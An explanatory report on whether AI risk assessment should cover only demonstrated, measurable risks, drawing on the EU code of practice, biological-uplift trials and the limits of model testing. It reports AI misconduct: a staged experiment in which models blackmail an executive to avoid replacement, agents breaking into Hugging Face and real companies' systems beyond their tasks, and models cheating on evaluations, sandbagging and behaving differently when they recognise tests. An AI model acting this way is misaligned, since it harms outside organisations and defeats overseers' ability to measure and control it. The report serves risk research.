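# Should AI risk assessment be limited to what is technically feasible and already researched?

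## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI risk assessment means working out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and whether it is acceptable. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write text, code and do many other tasks) carry out these assessments under their own written policies and, in some places, under law. Companies, governments and scholars disagree about which risks the assessments should have to cover. Some say they should cover only risks that somebody has already demonstrated, that existing tests can measure and that existing safeguards can reduce. Opponents say this limit leaves out the most important risks, because new AI systems appear before researchers have gathered evidence about their risks or developed tests for them.

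The question comes up whenever a developer has to report on a new model. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of such models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, sets out a way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from these developers. A company that has signed the code writes a Model Report before it puts a model on the market and gives the EU's AI Office access to the report. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the results of the company's tests, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

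A developer writing such a report can assess the risk of cyberattacks by running the model on real software and counting the flaws the model finds. But suppose the developer has no test that specialists accept for another risk on the code's list, that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. This raises separate questions that people often answer as one: whether the developer must still assess the risk, how it should do so, and whether a regulator may require safeguards against it when nobody can say how large the risk is or how well the safeguards would work.

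### Risk, assessment and safeguards

A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. A one-in-ten chance of €10 million in damage and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of €10 billion in damage both give an expected loss of €1 million. Developers rarely have figures this precise, and the Commission's chapter also allows much cruder estimates, down to a one-word score such as "moderate". A harm that nobody can measure still has a probability and a severity, and these are not necessarily small just because they are unknown or known only roughly.

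The chapter divides risk assessment into three stages. In the first, identification, the developer lists the harms that could come from the model and writes scenarios for them. If the model is good at chemistry, one scenario might be that somebody uses it to make a nerve agent. In the second stage, analysis, the developer works out how probable and how severe each harm is. The chapter calls for five kinds of work here, of which testing the model is only one. The others are gathering information that does not depend on the particular model (past incidents, forecasts, interviews with experts), working out how the harm could come about, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. In the last stage, acceptance determination, the developer compares the result with criteria set in advance, leaves a safety margin for error, and decides whether to go ahead. The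 scheme is close to the general one for risk management outside AI. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's entry on *risk assessment*, which refers readers to the international standard ISO 31000, lists the stages as identification, analysis and "evaluation".

A mitigation, or safeguard, is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapon-making instructions and a rule that only vetted users may use a model's most sensitive abilities.

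A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, used as evidence about the harm it could cause or enable. A developer might give the model written questions about laboratory problems and compare its score with that of trained biologists. It might also run an uplift study, which compares how well one group of volunteers does a task with the model's help and how well a second group does it with only the internet. Both methods measure an ability. Connecting that ability to harm requires a risk model, which many people call a "threat model". This is a step-by-step account of how the AI model could lead to a given harm. For a biological weapon, the account would run from a person's intention, through instructions and materials, to production and release, and would mark the steps at which the AI model makes a difference.

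The remaining terms belong to company policy. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 100 experts produced this survey of the science, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A typical framework provision is that *if* a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological or chemical weapons, *then* the developer will tighten its security, control access and monitor use in real time. Such provisions are called if-then commitments.

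Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as job losses, but legal duties depend on the AI Act's meaning of the term.

### Four claims inside the limiting rule

This report uses "limiting rule" for the view that duties of assessment and mitigation should cover only what is demonstrated, measurable and technically feasible. A risk is demonstrated if it is supported by an observed harm or a test result, not by argument alone. It is measurable if there is a test whose results track the potential for the harm. "Technically feasible" means achievable with existing methods, but people apply it to harms (whether a model could cause them at all), tests and safeguards, so the claim "this is not technically feasible" is unclear unless we know which one the speaker means. A fourth term, "foreseeable", is weaker than the others. A risk is foreseeable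 if someone reasoning from present knowledge could expect it, even if nobody has seen it yet.

A risk can be demonstrated but poorly measured. Criminals already use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, and the harm is well documented, yet Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. In other cases, researchers build a sound test for an ability that no model has yet shown.

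The limiting rule itself contains four claims, each about a different duty:

1. The listing claim: a developer has to list only those risks that somebody has demonstrated.
2. The testing claim: a developer has to test only for risks that existing tests can measure, and for the others it owes neither a new test nor an estimate by other means.
3. The safeguard claim: a regulator may require only safeguards that existing methods can deliver.
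4. The trigger claim: the duty to add safeguards begins only with strong evidence, such as an actual harm or a test that clearly shows the dangerous ability. A failure to rule the harm out is not enough.

The testing and safeguard claims are undisputed if they mean only that a company cannot run a test that nobody has invented or install a filter that nobody knows how to build. The dispute is over whether the developer may then set aside a risk that it cannot test for, or release a model even though no adequate safeguard exists. The limiting rule allows both. Not releasing the model is always technically feasible, whatever it costs, and the Commission's chapter includes it among the measures open to a developer whose model poses unacceptable risks. So a defender of the safeguard claim must mean something narrower by a feasible safeguard, roughly one that allows the release to go ahead.

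A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. In 2025, for example, several developers had models that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The models could give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but it was hard to tell how far the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials would still stop a novice. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies could not rule out such help through testing before release, and that they released the models with additional safeguards. That decision goes against the trigger claim, because the companies acted on a failure to rule the harm out. But it is compatible with the safeguard claim, because they used protections they already knew how to apply.

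Holden Karnofsky, one of the people who developed the idea of if-then commitments, combined the claims in almost the opposite way. Under his proposal, as the AI policy publication Transformer described it in 2024, restrictions would wait until a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which is close to the trigger claim. The company could then deploy the model only if a determined person "would reliably fail" to get such advice out of it, and would have to store it so that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. The deployment condition conflicts with the safeguard claim because it applies even if no existing method can meet it, in which case the model stays unreleased. The proposal also conflicts with the listing claim, because a company has to name the dangerous ability and test for it regularly before any model has shown it.

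An official might also reject the listing claim but accept the testing claim. They might want the novice's weapon on every developer's list, so that somebody is responsible for watching it, but think a probability estimate should not be compulsory because it would be guesswork without a good uplift study. An argument for one of the four claims therefore does not necessarily support the others. For example, the lack of a good test may be a reason not to require a probability estimate, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the risk off the list.

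### The evidence dilemma

The trigger claim stems from what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The capabilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

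The AI Act shows how an early rule can become outdated. It presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote, on the day it came out, that this threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. By mid-2025 they were citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not capture.

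Waiting is a problem mainly because major legislation usually takes years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. In the year before the 2026 report, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a person's work to about half an hour. Transformer warned that if lawmakers begin only after a model has crossed a tripwire, and the law then takes another 24 months, the protection may come too late.

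Evidence about AI risks emerges slowly for two reasons. The first is scientific, because results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, a problem researchers call the evaluation gap. The second is that developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, including what data went into training, what safety problems came up, and how the models did on internal tests. More research would help with the first problem, and disclosure could reduce the second fairly soon.

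The dilemma is also more serious for some duties than for others. A premature safeguard requirement can impose a large burden and be hard to undo. Listing and investigating a risk also takes staff time and attention, but it produces some of the evidence that policymakers lack. Someone worried about acting too early therefore has a stronger reason to accept the trigger claim than the listing claim. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations in their report, including on how to resolve the dilemma.

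Many critics of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers write and follow safety plans, called for limits on risk assessment and asked for "evidence-based policy" instead of the bill. With a related emphasis, the US Department of Commerce announced that the US government's testing centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page keeps that wording under the centre's new name. The EU chapter's recitals, by contrast, include the precautionary principle, which holds that incomplete evidence does not by itself justify postponing protection. Carpenter (2026) also argues against waiting in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, and wants the US government to have the most severe AI risks priced in advance, as insurers already price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

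## What it takes to demonstrate a risk

A rule that covers only demonstrated risks has to specify how much evidence counts as a demonstration. Evidence that an AI model could cause harm ranges from a bare suggestion to years of accident figures. The table lists seven kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
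| Conjecture | Somebody names a harm without explaining how it would come about | Looking for a pathway | Whether a pathway exists |
| Argued pathway | A risk model that gives reasons for each step from the AI model to the harm | Listing the risk, designing tests, making a rough estimate | Whether any existing model can do its part |
| Component ability | A test in which a model performs one of the steps | Dropping the assumption that this step will stop people | Whether the other steps will stop them |
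| Staged behaviour | A model does the harmful thing in an artificial situation that researchers built | Rejecting the claim that models never do this | How often it would happen in ordinary use |
| Controlled study | People with the model do better at a relevant task than similar people without it | An estimate of how much the model helps those people with that task | The effect on other people, with later models, or in a real attempt |
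| Incident | A harm or a breach in the real world | Treating the harm as possible in practice and studying its causes | How often it will happen again |
| Repeated harm with statistics | Enough recorded cases to calculate a rate | A probability for similar systems in similar conditions | The rate for new kinds of system, and for harms too rare to count |

Under the earlier definition, everything from component ability downwards in the table counts as demonstrating a risk, from a high score on a virology quiz to ten years of hospital records. Someone who defends the limiting rule and accepts quiz scores as evidence is therefore asking developers to assess far more risks than someone who accepts only recorded incidents.

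Stronger kinds of evidence are narrower. An argument can cover models that nobody has built yet, whereas a controlled study covers particular models, one task and one group of people, and starts to go out of date when a better model appears. Ranking evidence by strength also takes no account of how bad the harm would be. If a harm could kill millions of people, requiring statistics before acting amounts to deciding not to act until the harm has happened.

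### Help with biological weapons

Making a virus in a laboratory takes skills that people usually learn from a supervisor, and some argue that a chatbot answering questions at expert level might take the supervisor's place. In an early classroom exercise, people without scientific training got chatbots to provide information that could be misused. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that the exercise had no control group, so nobody could tell how much the participants would have found with a search engine.

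Two studies in early 2024 compared people with and without access to a language model. RAND, a US research organisation, had small teams spend seven weeks planning a simulated biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, written tasks about creating a biological threat, and let some of them use its GPT-4 model. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that neither study found a statistically significant effect (one too large to put down easily to chance). Both results are now out of date because they concern models several generations old. They were also weak evidence of safety at the time, because studies this small can easily miss a modest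 benefit.

The next year's results looked different. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. This was one of the cases in which a company could not rule out that its model would meaningfully help novices, and added safeguards before release. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Both tests measured only written plans and answers.

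*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One had the internet, and the other had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They were trained only in safety and, in a four-hour course, in how to use a language model. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced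 them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

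The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few participants finished. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, and the actual rates were far lower. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if the models doubled a novice's odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if they tripled them. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, which suggests some benefit. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on untrained people. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, because novices will get better at using the models and developers will connect the models to better tools.

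The effect was much larger on written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a right answer. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. But the two groups scored about the same on a long-form virology task, which the researchers attribute to everyone having received the key scientific paper. The models may have helped mostly by finding the right material, which participants didn't need to do for that task.

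Both results can be right. Experts write the questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. The models gave participants in the laboratory usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Some of the skill is also physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

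A laboratory project also takes several steps, so help with one step raises the chance of finishing by a limited amount. Suppose a project needs three independent steps that each succeed half the time. It will succeed one time in eight, and making one step certain raises that only to one in four. A written test can show that a model has removed one obstacle, but the person's chance of finishing still depends mostly on the others. Those other obstacles may shrink too. The 2026 review reports that AI agents already outperform the median expert on designing DNA fragments and on laboratory automation tasks, and it suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices.

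Even a clear laboratory effect would not measure risk, which also depends on how many people try and what else stops them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect. That is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it shows how much judgement is needed to get from the best available experiment to the probability that a regulator wants to know.

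### AI agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running programs or sending requests to websites. The idea that such systems might break the limits set for them began as an argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reasoned that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. Other researchers worried about "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early, harmless example from about a decade before, in which a program learned to circle in a boat-racing game and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

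Once models could act as agents, researchers began testing their behaviour in staged scenarios. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed sixteen models from several developers in a fictional company and gave them access to its email. In one scenario, the model could read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Sceptics objected that the researchers had written the story to make blackmail the obvious move, which is a fair objection to any claim about how often models would do this. But the experiment did refute the claim that a model trained to be harmless would never attempt blackmail.

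A comparable real incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym and weaker safeguards than its public products have. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the prescribed way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained what OpenAI describes as limited private data.

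The investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly after information about how the test was scored, so that they could make impossible tasks look solved. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task and unethical. The attack was also pointless, because the agents had already worked out the answers that the scorer accepted, and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found them. They carried on because they expected such a check. No human had directed the attack, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

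This investigation was more independent than most, but OpenAI set its scope and could redact what the investigators published. The three investigators had six days on site and far too many records to read, so they used AI agents to search them, including for signs of deception. The model they used for this had taken part in the attack. They did not examine whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances. The number of agents and the course of events are fairly certain because the message board survives, but the account of motives is less certain.

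The break-in led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing a hacking exercise and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

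In July, Anthropic first interpreted these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had withdrawn that interpretation. It had rerun Mythos 5 from midway through the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now speaks of biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and says its pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Even after an incident is recorded, it can take weeks of experiments to learn what it demonstrates.

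None of this gives a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in twelve, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The institute repeated a single hacking challenge, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute deliberately gave the model internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm and said the conditions did not reflect commercial use. Most of the nearly 2,000-fold difference between the two rates probably comes from what the models were doing and what they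 could access.

A lack of incidents is also evidence, but it is easy to overrate. After reviewing Anthropic's case, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. As a rule of thumb, if *n* comparable and independent runs pass without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so a thousand clean runs are compatible with one failure in 333. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in a test two months before METR's review, and nobody found it until August. Because it happened in a test, it does not contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows how long a break-in can go undetected.

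### Harm that did not come on the expected scale

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story for several paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the next nine months it released increasingly large versions and watched for misuse, while partner institutions studied the model. Readers in one survey rated the credibility of the model's news text at 6.9 out of 10. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two graduate students had published a replica of about the same size.

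GPT-2 could write convincing short text, and the argument about misuse started from this component ability. The later steps of the argument were weak because spammers and propagandists already had cheap writers, GPT-2 was hard to steer, and distributing the text still took most of the effort. Far better models have since become available to everybody, and criminals now use AI-generated content for scams and fraud. Bengio and colleagues also report that in experiments AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. OpenAI was roughly right about the kind of harm, but GPT-2 was too weak to cause it.

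Something similar happened with elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which some 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. AI-made fakes were a large part of the concern, and about half the world's adults lived in countries that would vote that year. Soon afterwards, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the primary. But fakes did not become as common as feared. Meta reported at the end of the year that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation on elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated around major votes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, went through 78 cases of AI use in elections collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found that half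 involved no intent to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

These counts are incomplete because fact-checkers see only part of what circulates and little of what is sent privately. Nobody measured the effect on votes. Preparation by election officials and platforms may also have prevented some of the harm. The tools for making video and voices have improved greatly since 2024, so the counts are weak evidence about later elections. They are still evidence against the forecast that AI fakes would swamp the 2024 elections.

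### Risk compared with what?

Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cheap alternatives assumes that a risk must be new relative to what people can already do. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given model and the risk without it, all else being equal. If a would-be poisoner can find the same recipe in a library, a chatbot that recites it adds little risk, even if the transcript looks alarming. This is why uplift studies have a control group and why the classroom exercise proved so little. OpenAI's framework for severe risks includes a similar criterion, that a risk be "net new".

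How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and the developer tested whether a pre-launch version of its new model, Beam, helped them more than Kimi K3, an existing model. This comparison is sensible because the developer wanted to know how much releasing Beam would add to the danger. But even if Beam helped no more than Kimi K3, both models could have helped a great deal. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance, and the developer treats it as one piece of evidence among several.

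A rule that compares each new model only with the latest competing one can also let risk build up. Suppose each new model makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as its predecessor did, and every developer regards this as a small addition. After five releases, the novice is 3.7 times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.3⁵). A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show this growth, but it would also hold a developer responsible for help that people could get elsewhere anyway. A regulator interested in society's total exposure needs the fixed baseline, while a company deciding on one release has reason to look at both comparisons.

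Marginal risk is therefore a much better reason to require a comparison than to leave a risk out of the assessment altogether. The comparison takes a study, and nobody can know beforehand that the difference will be small.

### Lags and false alarms

The Hugging Face break-in came eighteen years after Omohundro's argument but only about thirteen months after Anthropic's blackmail experiment. A law begun after that experiment would have come too late if it took the 24 months that Transformer assumed. There was also a lag inside OpenAI. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

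In biology, evidence about the risks of AI models keeps appearing after the models are released. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and developers released stronger models in between. If a rule required such a study before any safeguard, safeguards would always be based on evidence about the previous generation of models. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 acted on written tests and planning trials, and the laboratory study has neither confirmed nor removed the concern.

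The false alarms show the opposite danger. GPT-2 could do one step of the feared process impressively, and people guessed the rest. The election forecasts started from a real incident but overestimated the scale. A component ability or a single incident is therefore poor evidence of how much harm will follow, and anyone who wants to impose a burdensome measure on that basis should also have to argue for the missing steps. How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. The response to GPT-2 delayed one model's release by nine months, during which OpenAI and its partners studied how people might misuse it. A law restricting all language models in 2019 would have been a far worse mistake.

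These cases are famous, so we can't use them to estimate what share of warnings about AI come true. But watching for agents that break out of their tests would have wasted little effort, even if the argument for it had been wrong.

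## What tests can measure and what they cannot show

Most of the evidence in these cases came from tests, and a developer who has to judge a new model before release has little else that is specific to it. A risk is measurable if the results of some test track the potential for the harm. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which contains the safety chapter described earlier, makes this more exact. It requires a model evaluation to have three properties:

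- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the situation the testers set up, with no flaw in the method that could explain it away. Large samples, repeated runs and keeping the test questions out of the training data all help.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Testers can support this by recording how the test setting differs from the real one.
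- Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

Strictly, then, a risk is measurable if a test with all three properties exists for the relevant ability or behaviour, and a risk model connects that ability or behaviour to the harm. A virology quiz can perfectly test what an AI model knows about viruses and still be a poor measure of the risk of a biological attack, because knowledge is only one of the steps towards an attack. A test can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, and this depends on the AI model being tested, so a test that worked well for one generation may not work for the next.

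### How tests fall short of the standard

METR's "time horizon", a well-known measure of AI progress, shows how hard the standard is to meet. It is the length of software task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that models had almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. A modest improvement in ability could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, took a much larger improvement. This is a problem of internal validity, because equal proportional increases in human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI.

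External validity is also a problem, because a long time horizon on coding tasks is weak evidence about work whose quality is hard to check. A computer can check the answers to many of METR's tasks, and developers have trained models heavily on such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR reported results in November 2026 on tasks that need more judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

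Outsiders can at least examine the time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours might really be about 4 hours or 23. That uncertainty matters little to a forecaster who wants the trend, but more to a company that has promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a fixed level of ability.

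Outsiders cannot check the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The EU code partly addresses this kind of secrecy because it lets a company show that its tests are reproducible by securely sharing its data, code and methods with the AI Office.

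Models can also undermine a test by cheating. A model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has actually exploited a flaw in the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to the newsletter post *the purchasable half* by scenarica, AISI ran five models 475 times each in July 2026. The post gives cheating rates for four of them, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit cheating when asked, and Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of the runs in which it cheated. A tester who looks only at final scores will count these runs as successes and overestimate the model's ability.

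### Why a low score is only a lower bound

If a model completes a task without cheating, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have written a poor prompt, allowed too little computing time or left out a tool. Safety training can also make a model refuse a request that it could have carried out. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

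Elicitation tries to bring this lower bound closer to the true value. Testers try different prompts, give the model more time and better software, and sometimes train it further on the task. The EU code requires developers to elicit capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse the model could. If a criminal group could connect the model to hacking software, a test without that software is inadequate. Developers must also test the model as customers are likely to use it, including with the tools it will have. The code also requires developers to give testers adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. It describes at least 20 working days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

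Even good elicitation can only show what people can get out of a model at the time of testing. After release, users find better prompts, and developers build new tools around the model and let it compute for longer. The pre-release test results then understate what the model can do, even if the model itself has not changed.

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The code counts this as a form of deception and gives the example of a model that does so when it detects an evaluation. Better prompts might not help in that case, because the model would be working against the testers.

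The same logic applies to tests of behaviour. One run in which a model attempts blackmail proves that it can happen, but a hundred runs without blackmail do not rule it out.

### When a model reaches the top of the test

High scores can also mislead, because a test stops distinguishing between models once they can do nearly everything in it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. A model that completes almost all of them might manage tasks that take people 12 hours or 100, and the test can't show which. METR has since added much longer tasks.

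A test for a dangerous ability may also leave out the hard part. OpenAI's o3 beat most virology experts on written questions, but the later laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. The written test was useful while models did badly on it, because a model that fails basic questions about viruses, even after careful elicitation, is very unlikely to be a useful tutor for somebody building a biological weapon. Once models pass, the test can neither rule out the danger nor show that it is real. The developer then needs a harder test or some other way to decide, and some company frameworks treat a threshold as crossed when the company cannot rule that out.

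### How much a clean record shows

Testing is especially weak for failures that are rare but serious. Suppose that each use of a model leads to a failure with probability *p*, and that testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that every trial is clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

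Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of thumb in the previous section. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of trials would show no failures.

Ten thousand clean trials give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. If people use the model 100 million times, a rate of 0.03% means 30,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and testers cannot tell which from these trials. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, they would need about 300 million clean trials.

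Even this limit holds only under strong assumptions. The trials must be independent. If testers run 100 scenarios 100 times each but the model always responds to a given scenario in the same way, they effectively have only 100 trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. AISI acknowledges that its own sabotage testing covers only a limited number of scenarios. The trials must also resemble real use, including strange requests and long sessions that testers may not think of, and the testers must notice every failure.

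Finally, the model has to behave the same way whether or not it recognises the test. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but fails with probability *p* in unrecognised tests and in real use. Only about a tenth of the trials then provide evidence about *p*, so the limit rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*. Ten thousand clean trials would be compatible with 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials put no limit on *p*, however many the testers run.

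### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year. It had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which widened the evaluation gap and meant that dangerous abilities could go undetected.

Later evidence points the same way. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on its capability tests, that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's time-horizon measure depends on knowing how long people take to complete tasks, but no person succeeded at some of the tasks in the data, so METR had to estimate those times. Open-ended tasks are also hard to measure because a person may have to judge the result.

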